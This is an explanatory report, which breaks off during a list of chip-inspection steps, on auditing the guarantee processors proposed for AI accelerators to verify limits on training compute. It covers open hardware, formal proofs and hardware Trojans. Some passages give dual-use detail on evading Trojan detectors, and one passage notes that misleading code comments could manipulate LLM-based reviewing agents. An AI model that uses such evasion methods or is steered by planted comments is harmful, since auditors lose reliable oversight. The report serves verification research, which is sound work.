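# Auditing Open-Source Guarantee Hardware on AI Chips Without Trusting the Chip's Owner

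## Guarantee processors and the parties who must trust them

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a proposed security system for the chips that train and run large AI models. Each chip would share a sealed enclosure with a much smaller processor that would observe the chip's work, check it against agreed rules and sign statements about the result. A company could use such a statement to show a regulator that it kept a training run under a legal limit, and a state could show the same to a rival state. Neither would have to hand over the model, the code or the training data.

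The idea comes from work on international agreements about AI. Governments that compete in AI have little reason to restrain their own developers unless they can confirm that the others do the same, and ordinary inspection would mean opening their most valuable laboratories to a competitor. A neutral inspector who reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would solve this, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find one whom all the major powers trust. They propose a device to do the job instead in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

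A guarantee processor sits in the data centre of the chip's owner, the party whose conduct is in question. The owner can physically access the device at any time, and an owner that is a state also has first-rate laboratories. An auditor (any outside party that wants to rely on the device's signed statements but does not trust the owner) therefore needs a way to check the device itself.

### The parts of the device

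The accelerator is the chip that does the heavy arithmetic. Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactures.

The guarantee processor is a general-purpose processor, ideally open source and standardised, that sits beside the accelerator or on the same piece of silicon. It can read the data and instructions going to and from the accelerator, along with some of the accelerator's internal state. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this design an interlock if everything entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass through the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor holds a secret key, which it can use to add a digital signature to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that secret key and that nobody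 has changed the message since.

The secure enclosure is the physical barrier around both the guarantee processor and the accelerator. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps traces of interference for an inspector to find. A tamper-responsive one automatically wipes the secret keys and can also permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify what an accelerator has done, but that promises about what it will do also require tamper response.

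The rules are stored in firmware, the low-level code that runs beneath a device's ordinary software. In some configurations the guarantee processor only verifies, and the owner decides which statements to pass on, while in others it enforces the rules by blocking work that breaks them. The rules must be changeable without new hardware, but only by the right parties. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for a "k of n" scheme, in which the device computes a fingerprint of the new firmware, ignores signatures from unlisted parties and repeat signatures from the same party, and installs the update once k of the n listed parties have validly signed. An update can also change the list. Because an owner could decline an unwelcome update, an enforcing device might also need a new licence every few months that specifies the oldest firmware version still allowed.

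Guarantee processors rely on two standard techniques. Secure boot is a start-up check that lets the device run firmware only if an approved key has signed it. It is usually paired with rollback protection, which refuses old versions so that an owner can't reinstall one with a known vulnerability. Secure boot can fail under physical attack. The most common method is to swap the firmware and disturb the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, which can make an unprotected device accept a bad signature.

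Attestation is a device's signed statement to a remote party about its identity and the firmware it runs. Secure boot, by contrast, restricts which firmware the device can run. An attestation can be trusted only while the signing key stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can use a laptop to forge attestations indistinguishable from the device's own.

### One statement, from measurement to auditor

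Suppose a developer wants to prove that it trained a model with fewer than X floating-point operations (FLOPs). Regulators use this total as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. Training runs on thousands of accelerators, so no single guarantee processor measures the whole total. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to assemble it.

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor then picks a new session identifier and sets its counter to zero.
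2. As the accelerator works, the guarantee processor counts operations, whether from built-in performance counters, from the code the accelerator executes or from its power use.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every source that could have influenced that data, with a count for each. The receiving processor adds the sources it lacks and, for the ones it already has, keeps the higher count.
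4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor adds up the log and signs either the detailed version or the bare claim "less than X".
5. The auditor looks up the device's public key and checks the signature.

The log has to list each source separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and passes it back. If the log kept only a running total, the first accelerator would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 operations instead of the correct 3,000. A log for a million sources takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators already exchange.

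Outside data is harder to handle. A developer could feed in the results of an earlier training run disguised as ordinary training data, and the earlier operations would not be counted. Petrie and Aarne offer two defences, both using a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change). Either an auditor has inspected the data and vouches for the hash, or the hash must be old, say three months. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer chaining runs together to reach 10<sup>27</sup> would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. A smaller problem is that the scheme may not count work towards messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts at synthetic training text.

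The auditor ultimately receives one line of text and a valid signature. The signature proves only that somebody used a certain key, so the auditor needs other grounds for believing that the key sits inside an intact device whose counter works. The auditor also needs a source for the public key. Normally the manufacturer supplies the table of keys. For agreements between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them.

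A negative claim requires more evidence. To show that it has never trained a model above X, a developer would have to account for all its workloads and show that they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting.

### Origin and status

The concept comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In his original version, the device would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by itself, with no software bugs and no way to tamper with it. It would report to nobody, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, lists four layers: a secure processor, the inputs it needs, tamper detection with self-disablement, and an offline power source. It forecasts compelling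 prototypes by the end of 2025 and cites as a benefit that chip registries and human inspections would be unnecessary. It leaves the security of the assembly chain out of scope. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), the same month.

The fullest account is a three-part report that ARIA commissioned, dated April 2025. It consists of an overview by Petrie and colleagues, a technical volume by Petrie and Aarne, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by Aarne and Petrie (2025), which covers treaties and production oversight. The memo's device was meant to make inspection unnecessary, but Petrie and colleagues argue that no one could justify that much trust in hardware without a record of wide use, and that early devices will probably need occasional physical inspections,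 which require a registry of owners and locations.

The first funding came from a 2024 grant round, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson funded the round, which was meant to show that the technology was feasible and help it mature. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Security Layers Project* lists one award of $778,000 to a company called Earendil, but the entry is flagged "Needs attention", so the figure is provisional.

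Petrie and Aarne mention one existing hardware prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use from outside. This is far short of a processor on the data path inside a sealed enclosure. Among related commercial products, Nvidia's confidential computing gives some evidence of what software a GPU was running, but as of April 2025 Nvidia did not claim that it withstands sophisticated physical tampering.

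The rest has only been proposed. Petrie and Aarne aim for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centre build-outs, and outline a third-party effort costing $10 million to $100 million. They estimate that designing an open-source guarantee processor alone would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that reaching deployment would take two to four years if integration goes smoothly. Building the hardware into new accelerators would be slower. Their rough estimate is that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. The think tank IFP, in an undated essay, proposes a three-year programme of around $30 million that would end with a prototype working in a relevant environment but not ready for production. None of these documents describes a complete flexHEG that has been built, but the dated ones stop in 2025, so they don't cover anything laboratories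 may have built during 2026.

### Three requirements about trust

Petrie and Aarne give 25 requirements for a full system. They range from what the device can do and how well it resists attack to cost, cooling and network speed, and three bear directly on auditing:

- Requirement 11: no backdoors for secret surveillance or control.
- Requirement 12: no intentional security flaws that would let insiders get around the guarantees.
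- Requirement 13: third parties can verify that the system operates as expected.

Requirement 11 mainly protects the owner, and requirement 12 mainly protects the auditor. Requirement 13 lets either of them know that the other two are met. An honest, skilled designer could satisfy 11 and 12 in private and still fail 13, because outsiders who cannot examine a device have no evidence that it is sound.

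The main argument for a separate guarantee processor is that it can be smaller, simpler and less sensitive to performance than a frontier accelerator, and its maker can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. The accelerator is a vast proprietary design, tuned for speed, that its designer will not publish. A separate processor also lets an auditor get some assurance about an accelerator that the auditor does not trust at all.

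Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that hardware integrated deeply into the accelerator would be harder for an attacker to disable, but it would also be harder to audit and to reuse on other chips. As a compromise, they propose a distinct block on the accelerator's die with a published design. A faster option is to write new firmware for processors that accelerators or their network cards already contain, but auditors would then have the harder task of verifying that code on a proprietary chip does what it should.

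It is also unclear how small the guarantee processor can stay. Petrie and Aarne want it to double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, store months of logs, resist voltage attacks and, in the network-card version, handle encryption at 800 gigabits per second or control separate hardware that does. Each of these jobs adds circuitry or code for someone to review, so the argument from simplicity, which is strong for a modest guarantee processor, weakens as the processor takes on more of them.

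### Covert and overt adversaries

How much a device must withstand depends on how its owner would cheat. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, so traces of tampering deter it if inspectors are likely to find them. An overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly, so traces don't deter it, and the device has to disable the accelerator before the adversary can bypass the rules.

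Petrie and Aarne apply the distinction to several scenarios, three of which matter here. In domestic oversight, the owner is a company acting as a covert adversary. Fear of whistleblowers would keep the number of conspirators small, and random inspections would limit physical tampering to methods that are hard to spot or to a few devices that the company could report as lost. The group could still be sizable, since dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the modifications that let its cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

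In treaty verification the owner is a state. It is still assumed to cheat covertly, since verification would be pointless against a state ready to cheat openly, but it may have hundreds of specialists and may also have helped design or manufacture the device. Petrie and Aarne imagine flaws such as an enclosure that can be defeated by one particular type of laser attack, or interlock components whose wiring interferes electrically under conditions an attacker can create. They acknowledge that it may be very difficult to protect against such flaws with confidence.

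Treaty enforcement adds the overt adversary, a state that renounces its commitments and could set thousands of experts to work on its own devices. A flaw in the logic might let it compromise all of its chips at once, while a physical attack takes time and equipment for each chip. The number of chips an attacker must break depends on the goal. One may be enough to steal a model, but escaping a licence requirement could take thousands or millions. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for security good enough that circumvention is not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, rather than perfect security.

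### Four trust cases

Those scenarios describe the owner's motives. Who made the device matters at least as much for an audit, and there are four possible cases.

The auditor may trust the manufacturer but not the owner. A national regulator is roughly in this position when it oversees a domestic developer whose chips come from a supplier the regulator knows well. The manufacturer can vouch for the chip and its keys, so the open questions are mostly about what happened after delivery.

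The auditor may also distrust both the owner and the manufacturer without suspecting that they cooperate. For example, a country might rely on statements from data centres in one rival bloc, generated by devices manufactured in another. A hidden flaw might then serve the manufacturer's government without the owner knowing about it, but the auditor cannot count on the owner's ignorance.

The owner and the manufacturer may also work together, as when a state's own foundries produce the guarantee processors that will report on that state. This is the worst case for the auditor, because the owner knows how to use any deliberate flaw and the production records come from the same colluding parties.

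Finally, the owner may distrust the auditor's side. If rivals helped design the device, it might spy on its owner or sabotage the accelerators, either by shutting them down on a signal or by introducing small unpredictable errors. Petrie and Aarne compare such errors to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (February 2025) describes what each side must be able to trust. The owner must be able to trust that the device will never expose or corrupt the owner's data, whatever firmware is installed later, and will block work only under openly disclosed policies. The governing authority must be able to trust that it can block computations whatever the owner tries, even if foreign governments covertly help the owner.

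The owner may also be suspicious in any of the other three cases, and usually will be when the parties are rival states. Remedies for one side can then hurt the other. Using several guarantee processors from different manufacturers, each checking the rest, would make a single backdoor less useful for cheating, but Petrie and Aarne note that it may also raise the risk of one compromised part sabotaging the owner's chips.

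### Six claims behind "the device can be audited"

The statement "this model was trained with less than X operations" can be false for different reasons, and evidence that rules out one may not rule out the others. An audit therefore has to support six separate claims.

1. The design is sound. The published circuit and firmware contain no exploitable bug or planted weakness, and the rule itself is right. A counter that misclassifies some operations would undercount on a perfectly built device.
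2. The chip matches the design. Nobody added or changed a circuit on the way from the reviewed files to the finished silicon.
3. The reviewed firmware runs, and the keys are safe. This covers the key that signs statements and also the keys that authorise updates, since a thief who holds enough of the latter can install a different counter.
4. The device is unaltered since someone last checked it. An owner with the right laboratory tools might open the enclosure and reset the count.
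5. Its inputs are true. The counter may work faultlessly on false readings, or a hidden bridge may join two clusters that the guarantee processors treat as separate.
6. Every relevant accelerator carries one. Aarne and Petrie warn of secretly manufactured chips without the mechanism and of stockpiles of legal ones; a developer with enough of either could run the forbidden training there while every guarantee processor in its declared data centres went on signing accurate statements.

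## What a published design lets an outsider check

An auditor can examine the design of a guarantee processor without visiting a data centre, because the design consists of files. The auditor needs access to those files, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne want the processor to be open source. The term "open source" comes from software and fits chips less well.

A hardware design is open source if its designers publish the files they edit themselves, under a licence that lets anyone study the design, change it and manufacture chips from it. For software, publishing the source is almost enough, since anyone with a free compiler can then produce the finished program. A chip's source has to go through several more conversions, using other companies' tools and data, before a factory can work from it. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, says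 that open hardware depends on open design software, an open process design kit (the package of rules and component data that a foundry gives its customers) and a foundry that allows publication.

Publishing a design lets an auditor choose any reviewer in the world, and an open-source licence that permits manufacture lets a second factory build the same device. An auditor could work with fewer rights, since a reviewer only needs to read the design, and a treaty could give inspectors confidential access to unpublished files.

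### From specification to masks

Engineers start with a specification, which describes in words and tables what the chip should do. They then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, a human-readable description of the registers that hold the chip's data and the logic that computes their next values at each clock tick. A synthesis program converts the RTL into a gate-level netlist, a list of individual logic gates and the wires between them. Other software positions the gates and draws the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils through which it prints each layer onto silicon.

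| Stage | In an open-source project | Usual obstacle to full publication |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Public | Some standards it relies on are open to members only |
| RTL | Public for the digital logic | Memories and analog blocks come from vendors as closed units |
| Netlist | Rarely public | It refers to cells in the foundry's confidential library |
| Layout | Rarely public | It contains the foundry's own cell drawings |
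| Masks | Closed | The foundry makes and keeps them |

Open process design kits exist only for old manufacturing processes. As of October 2024, Bellemare listed kits for 90, 130 and 180 nanometre processes, while leading accelerators use processes many generations newer. A stand-alone guarantee processor could therefore have a public layout if its designers accepted an old, slow process, but publishing the layout of a block on the accelerator's own die would require the foundry to change its policy.

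An auditor who obtains the netlist can test it against the RTL by equivalence checking, as Behnam (2018) describes in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*. A program connects the same inputs to both versions of the circuit and compares each pair of outputs with a gate that gives 1 if they differ. A solver then determines whether any input could produce a 1. If none can, the versions behave identically, and the auditor no longer has to trust the synthesis program. Without the netlist, the auditor can review only the RTL and would miss anything added afterwards. Behnam notes that attackers can insert a hardware Trojan (a deliberate hidden change to a circuit) at almost any stage, but tend to prefer the design stages because these don't require access to the foundry.

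### Open, reviewable, reviewed and proven

A design is open once it is published. It is reviewable if an outsider can also understand and run it, which takes documentation, tests, a statement of the threats it should withstand, and tools the outsider can get. It is reviewed once competent people have examined a particular version and reported what they looked at and what they found. A property of the design is proven when a computer has checked a mathematical argument that the property holds for a precise model of the design.

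A design can have any of these qualities without the others. Petrie and Aarne mention that the security logic on some of the small processors inside Nvidia's GPUs appears to be formally verified, but those processors are generally proprietary, so an outsider can't rerun the proof. Other designs are public for years without anyone qualified reading them. A review also goes out of date the next time the files change. An auditor therefore needs a fingerprint of the exact files used to make a given chip, and then has to check which reviews covered those files.

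### OpenTitan and Caliptra

The two most relevant open designs are both roots of trust. A root of trust is the small part of a device that must work correctly for every other security check to be reliable. It handles secure boot, key storage and attestation, so it could form the core of a guarantee processor. The parts that count operations or monitor an accelerator's traffic would still have to be designed and reviewed separately.

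lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, maintains OpenTitan, which began at Google. Nuvoton manufactures the project's main design, Earl Grey, a complete stand-alone security chip. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the chip was shipping in Chromebooks by March 2026 and was due in Google's data centres later that year. A successor is in development, and lowRISC promises in *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) that this work will stay public, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, into the first half of 2027.

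OpenTitan publishes its RTL, its documentation and, according to Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023), its testbenches. More than 40,000 tests run every night, and coverage (the share of the code and of the planned behaviours that the tests exercise) is above 90%. This is good evidence against ordinary mistakes but weak evidence against a Trojan, which does nothing until it receives its trigger and, as Behnam points out, can go undetected even with 100% code coverage. The repository has also grown from 2,500 recorded changes in 2019 to more than 29,200, so the name "OpenTitan" doesn't identify a design precisely enough for an audit.

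Parts of the finished chip stay closed. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* lists these as analog blocks such as the entropy source, foundry components such as memories and power circuits, and vendor-specific software. Paying members receive extra documentation, and the chips are not sold on the open market, so an outside laboratory can't simply order samples.

The closed analog part is very important for security. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes a block that contains clocks, voltage regulators, random number generators and the sensors that detect physical attacks. A device needs random numbers to generate secret keys, so if the generator's maker could predict its output, they could work out the keys. Tests in the open logic might not detect this, because a predictable sequence can still look random.

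Caliptra is a block designed to be built into data-centre chips, including GPUs. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded it in 2022, and the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, hosts it. The project publishes a specification, RTL and firmware, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the RTL in October 2025. In the specification, the CHIPS Alliance asks chipmakers to adopt the code unchanged, so auditors can apply one review to many products. The specification explicitly excludes how each company integrates the block into its silicon, so the netlist and layout remain private to the chipmaker.

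Anyone may contribute to Caliptra, but according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote of a committee made up of the four founding companies. All four are American companies that design AI accelerators. An auditor from a rival country can read all of the code but has no vote on what it includes.

Designs like these are small only in relative terms. EEJournal's *Caspia Launches New RTL Security Analyzer Enabling Agentic Silicon Security Verification* relays a vendor's statement that one popular, unnamed open-source root of trust has over 400 files, about 3 million gates and 500,000 lines of RTL. Reading it once at 1,000 lines a day would take about two working years.

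### What reviewers have found

Outside review of these projects does find flaws. NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023) reports 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team fixed before publication. Although Caliptra was open, it was not fully reviewable at that point because the current draft of one specification was private to members of a standards body. The auditors had to check the code against an outdated version.

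The German institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested finished OpenTitan chips with lasers and with precise side-channel measurements, which are used to try to extract secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* presents the outcome as reassuring but lists no specific flaws. The institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes it as a testing partner in the OpenTitan coalition, so it is less detached than "independent" suggests. The public catalogue of tests is more useful to a distrustful auditor, because a laboratory on the other side of a treaty could repeat them.

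AI agents found the largest recent set of bugs. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) ran an automated reviewer on parts of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, a related firmware project. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, but that count includes repeat findings from separate runs, so there may be fewer distinct bugs. The paper also draws on 34 other security-relevant bugs in Caliptra's core firmware that the maintainers had fixed since March 2026. Reviewers were therefore still finding flaws at a steady rate nearly three years after the first outside audit.

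After a chip is manufactured, nobody can fix flaws in its circuit or in its first start-up code, which sits in read-only memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-11836 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, records a Caliptra flaw that affects both the read-only code and the updatable firmware. The flaw allowed a token that unlocks debugging on one device to work on others that shared the same unlocking authority. The Caliptra project rates it as low severity, partly because an attacker would need access to the service that signs the tokens. In a guarantee processor, the auditor might distrust the operator of that service, and the rating would then be too low.

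### Proving one property

Tests and reviews sample a design's behaviour. Formal verification can cover all of it, for one property at a time.

Take a toy chip with a secret key k, a data register s and an output register o, whose value appears on the chip's pins. At each tick the chip receives a command c and a data word d. A prime marks the value after the tick:

- k′ = k
- s′ = d if c is WRITE, otherwise s
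- o′ = s if c is READ, otherwise 0

The proof must show that no sequence of inputs ever moves information about k to the pins. More exactly, if two copies of the chip start with different keys, k₁ and k₂, but the same values of s and o, and receive the same inputs, their pins must always agree. An observer then can't learn anything about the key from the pins.

The proof is by induction. The two copies agree on s and o at the start. Suppose they agree before some tick. The next value of s depends only on c, d and s, and the next value of o depends only on c and s. All of these are the same in both copies, so the copies still agree after the tick and therefore always agree. This holds for every pair of keys and for input sequences of any length.

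Now suppose a saboteur adds a counter n and a rule that puts k on the pins when n reaches 2<sup>40</sup>. A simulation running at 100,000 ticks a second would take about four months to get there. A proof checker can find the problem without running the counter, because it covers every pair of states that agree on s, o and n. When n = 2<sup>40</sup>, it finds that the next outputs can differ and reports the case. Some reports are false alarms about states that the chip can't reach, and an engineer then has to prove that those states are unreachable.

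Commercial tools do this on real designs. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) analysed a version of OpenTitan in which competition organisers had planted flaws. They checked for forbidden information flow and found a path from the registers that hold parts of an encryption key to a register that ordinary software could read.

A guarantee processor needs a more complicated property than the toy chip because it signs statements with its key, so its output has to depend on the key. The rule becomes "the key may affect the output only through the signing circuit", and a designer could hide a leak in that circuit. In several common signature schemes, each signature uses a fresh secret random number. A circuit that picks this number in a pattern known to an accomplice reveals the key to them, while every signature still verifies. Ruling this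 out takes a separate proof about how the circuit picks the number.

Any such proof also rests on assumptions, usually that closed memories and analog blocks behave as documented, that debugging ports are off, and that the chip starts in the right state. A proof about pins does not cover leaks through power use or radio emissions.

### Why a proof about a specification does not cover the chip

For example, researchers have completed an unusually ambitious security proof for Morello, a prototype processor from the chip designer Arm. Morello's instruction set (the specification of what each machine instruction does) includes CHERI, a scheme in which programs reach memory through protected tokens, called capabilities, that state which memory a program may use. The proof shows that no code can gain more access than it started with, except through defined hand-overs between security domains. The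 researchers describe the work on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

The model was 210,000 lines of definitions in a proof assistant. Preparing for the main proof took 23 person-months, the proof itself took two people about 24 person-months, and test generation and validation took another 17. The team found three errors in the specification that would have broken the guarantee, and Arm fixed them before manufacture.

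The team did not prove the Morello hardware correct, a task they call "beyond the current state of the art". They also assumed that no external debugger was active and did not verify the software that translated Arm's specification into the proof assistant's language.

More work on the proof cannot by itself close the gap between specification and chip, because the theorem has the form "any machine that behaves as specified has this property". If somebody adds a Trojan, the chip no longer behaves as specified, so the theorem is still true but does not apply to that chip. A proof about RTL is closer to the silicon but still depends on the chip behaving like the RTL. Equivalence checking can extend the result to the netlist, but linking it to a physical chip takes other methods, such as imaging.

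### Would many readers find a backdoor?

Publishing a chip's design files stops a backdoor only if the backdoor is in those files, qualified people read them, and at least one of them recognises the problem and reports it before manufacture. Each of these conditions can fail, so a backdoor could last even when many people can read the files, contrary to what advocates of open designs often argue.

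The closed analog blocks and the private layout are already exceptions to the first condition. Qualified readers are also scarcer than Google's count of more than 275 OpenTitan contributors suggests, because someone who can write one block can't necessarily search the whole design for sabotage.

Recognition is harder still, because a deliberate flaw can look like a slip. The organisers of the competitions that Paria and colleagues entered had planted flaws such as these in OpenTitan:

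- Debugging functions stayed enabled in chips marked as production units.
- A setting fixed at 1 switched off a defence against power measurements.
- An error alarm stayed silent until a counter passed a threshold.
- A self-test of the random number source always reported the same result.

A tired engineer could have left almost any of these flaws in by accident after a test session. The participants found them, but they knew there were flaws to find. Outside a competition, a saboteur who is caught can apologise, accept the correction and try again elsewhere. The correction removes the flaw whatever the motive was, so review is better at fixing a design than at deterring sabotage.

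Experts also disagree about what counts as a flaw. MacDonald and colleagues examined 56 findings that more than one Caliptra maintainer had judged. Pairs of maintainers agreed 51% of the time, which was no better than chance on a standard statistic. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a bug by itself, and another to whether the code lacked a required defence. Guarantee processors need many backup defences because their owners can attack them physically. A saboteur could remove one of these defences, and half the reviewers might consider the removal unimportant.

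A volunteer who finds a flaw has every reason to publish it, while a government's experts might keep it secret so that their own side could cheat later. But the rival might have found the same flaw and already be using it. A state that fears its rival's cheating more than it values its own chance to cheat should therefore report the flaw, though no evidence from civilian projects shows how states would actually choose. Rival reviewers do have one clear advantage over friendly ones in that they start out looking for sabotage.

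### Automated searches for Trojans

If few people are available to read the design, programs might do some of the checking. Early detectors relied on the fact that a Trojan is idle nearly all the time. Of the three that Behnam reviews, UCI looks for circuitry that never affected the results during testing, VeriTrust looks for inputs that never seemed to matter, and FANCI looks for wires that would hardly ever change an output. Other researchers responded with DeTrust, a Trojan design that evaded both VeriTrust and FANCI by spreading its trigger over several clock cycles so that each part looks ordinary. FANCI does not depend on the defender's tests, so an attacker can also run it privately and revise the Trojan until FANCI no longer flags it.

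More recent tools use language models. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* describes VeriChat, a tool built by researchers at the University of Florida. They hid a Trojan in an S-box, a small component of encryption hardware. When three particular bytes arrived in order, the Trojan leaked the key one bit at a time through a status light. VeriChat counted the circuit's memory elements, found several that an S-box would not need, simulated the trigger and produced a formal proof that the circuit could leak.

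The test was easy. The same team planted the Trojan and found it, and an S-box needs no memory of its own, so extra memory elements stand out more than they would among the thousands in a processor. The trigger was also only three bytes long. With random data, those bytes turn up about once in 17 million cycles, which a real chip running at 100 million cycles a second would complete in a fifth of a second. A 16-byte trigger would in practice never occur by chance. A human expert rated the factual accuracy of VeriChat's answers at 87.73%, so roughly one claim in eight was wrong.

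*Mjolnir* tested real code with unknown bugs, which makes it better evidence. One agent summarises the project's security rules, others each examine a source file, and another tries to reject their findings. A further agent then tries to reproduce the surviving findings as tests in the project's own tools. On Caliptra's runtime firmware, maintainers confirmed all 24 findings from three runs with one model, after the authors had settled six disputed cases. Four of the five authors did the work while at Google, which co-founded Caliptra, so this was not a fully outside review.

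Even with the better of two models, however, the tool found only 17 of the 34 known Caliptra bugs. With the weaker model, the agents that read the files found 18, but the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight of them. Results also varied between runs, with 16 of 25 issues appearing in only one of five. More runs would find more bugs, and the randomness also helps against saboteurs, because an attacker who tests their sabotage with the same tool can't be sure what the next run will catch.

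The bigger problem for an auditor is that MacDonald and colleagues designed the tool for honest developers. They assume that nothing in the code is meant to manipulate the agents, such as misleading comments. The sceptical agent must treat as safe any definition it can't find. That rule spares busy maintainers false alarms, but it is the wrong default when the code's developer is a suspect. An auditor of a rival's design would want to reverse it and accept many more false alarms.

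### Does publication help the attacker?

Attackers can read published designs too, so many chip companies hide or obscure theirs. The classic reply comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, with only the key needing to be secret. Each device can have its own key, so losing one key compromises one device, whereas a leaked design exposes every device that relied on the design being secret.

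Bellemare cites a group called SIMPLE-Crypto that applies the principle to chips. The group concedes that secrecy limits an attacker's understanding, but argues that it also prevents the public from judging and improving the defences. The case for openness is stronger than usual for guarantee processors. The owner may be a state that helped design the device and already has the files, so secrecy would mainly keep out the auditor. An owner without the files can still study the chip itself. Fraunhofer AISEC located the security-critical parts of OpenTitan by the faint light that its circuits emit while working, though it had help from the designers.

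The objection is stronger when nobody can repair the flaw. If a researcher publishes a hole in the read-only code of a million installed chips, every owner learns how to exploit it. AI tools that search code cheaply make this worse, because attackers can run them too. The sensible response is to publish the design early and do most of the searching before manufacture. *Mjolnir* scanned more than 800 proposed changes in three root-of-trust repositories over four months. The details of the enclosure's sensors may also be worth keeping secret, because designers still rely on attackers not knowing them.

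Kerckhoffs also assumed that the key could be kept from the enemy. A guarantee processor's key sits inside a chip in the owner's building, so publishing the design is safe only if the hardware can protect that key from someone with a laboratory and unlimited time.

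## Checking that a manufactured chip matches its design

Somebody could edit the layout after reviewers have finished checking it and just before the foundry makes its masks. Every chip made from those masks would carry the change, while the public files would stay unchanged. The foundry as a company need not be dishonest, since the edit could be made by one employee with access to the files or by an outsider who intercepts them on the way. Bellemare therefore treats "manufactured as per the secure design" as a separate trust assumption from the security of the design itself, and lists proof of fabrication (evidence that a physical chip matches its open design) as a challenge for future research.

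The label on a chip's package is weak evidence of what is inside. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang recalls surveying memory cards that were all labeled as the same 2-gigabyte Kingston product. He dissolved their plastic casings in acid and found a great variety of chips.

### Why testing the chip does not settle it

An auditor could run the chip and check that it gives the right answers, as chipmakers already do. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) reports that such tests are very efficient against common defects but poor at finding subtle ones. Security chips with defective random number generators, for example, have reached production. A hardware Trojan is harder to find than a defect because its author chose the conditions under which it acts.

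Suppose a Trojan stays idle until one particular 64-bit value arrives. A random test supplies that value with probability 1/2<sup>64</sup>, about 1 in 18 billion billion. After n independent tests, the chance of having hit it at least once is

1 − (1 − 2<sup>−64</sup>)<sup>n</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−n/2<sup>64</sup></sup>

At a generous rate of a billion tests a second, an auditor can run about 3.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> tests in a year. That gives about a 0.17% chance of finding a 64-bit trigger, and finding it would take 585 years on average. Running a thousand chips in parallel would raise the one-year chance to about 82%, so a 64-bit trigger is not completely out of reach, though a 16-byte (128-bit) trigger still is.

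Even if a test activates the trigger, the auditor still has to notice the effect. A chip that leaks a secret through its radio emissions would pass a test that only compares outputs.

Two other kinds of test are harder to rely on when the foundry is a suspect. Designers can build circuits into the chip that check whether it has changed, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that an attacker at the foundry can alter those circuits too. Engineers can also compare a chip's power use with that of a "golden" chip, one known to contain no malicious changes, but someone must first establish by other means that a particular chip is clean.

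### Taking a chip apart

The other method is to look at the circuit with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and can resolve individual transistors even in the newest chips. An SEM images only the surface, so the inspector has to remove whatever covers the circuit, which destroys the chip. A full inspection goes roughly as follows.

1. The inspector removes the package.
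2. Polishing or etching exposes one layer of the chip. The inspector can work down through the wiring from the front, or thin the silicon from the back until the lowest layers appear, where the transistors are.
3. The microscope takes thousands of pictures of the exposed layer. An inspector who wants every layer repeats this step after each round of polishing.
4. Software stitches the pictures into one large image. Small errors at this stage shift, stretch or rotate parts of it.
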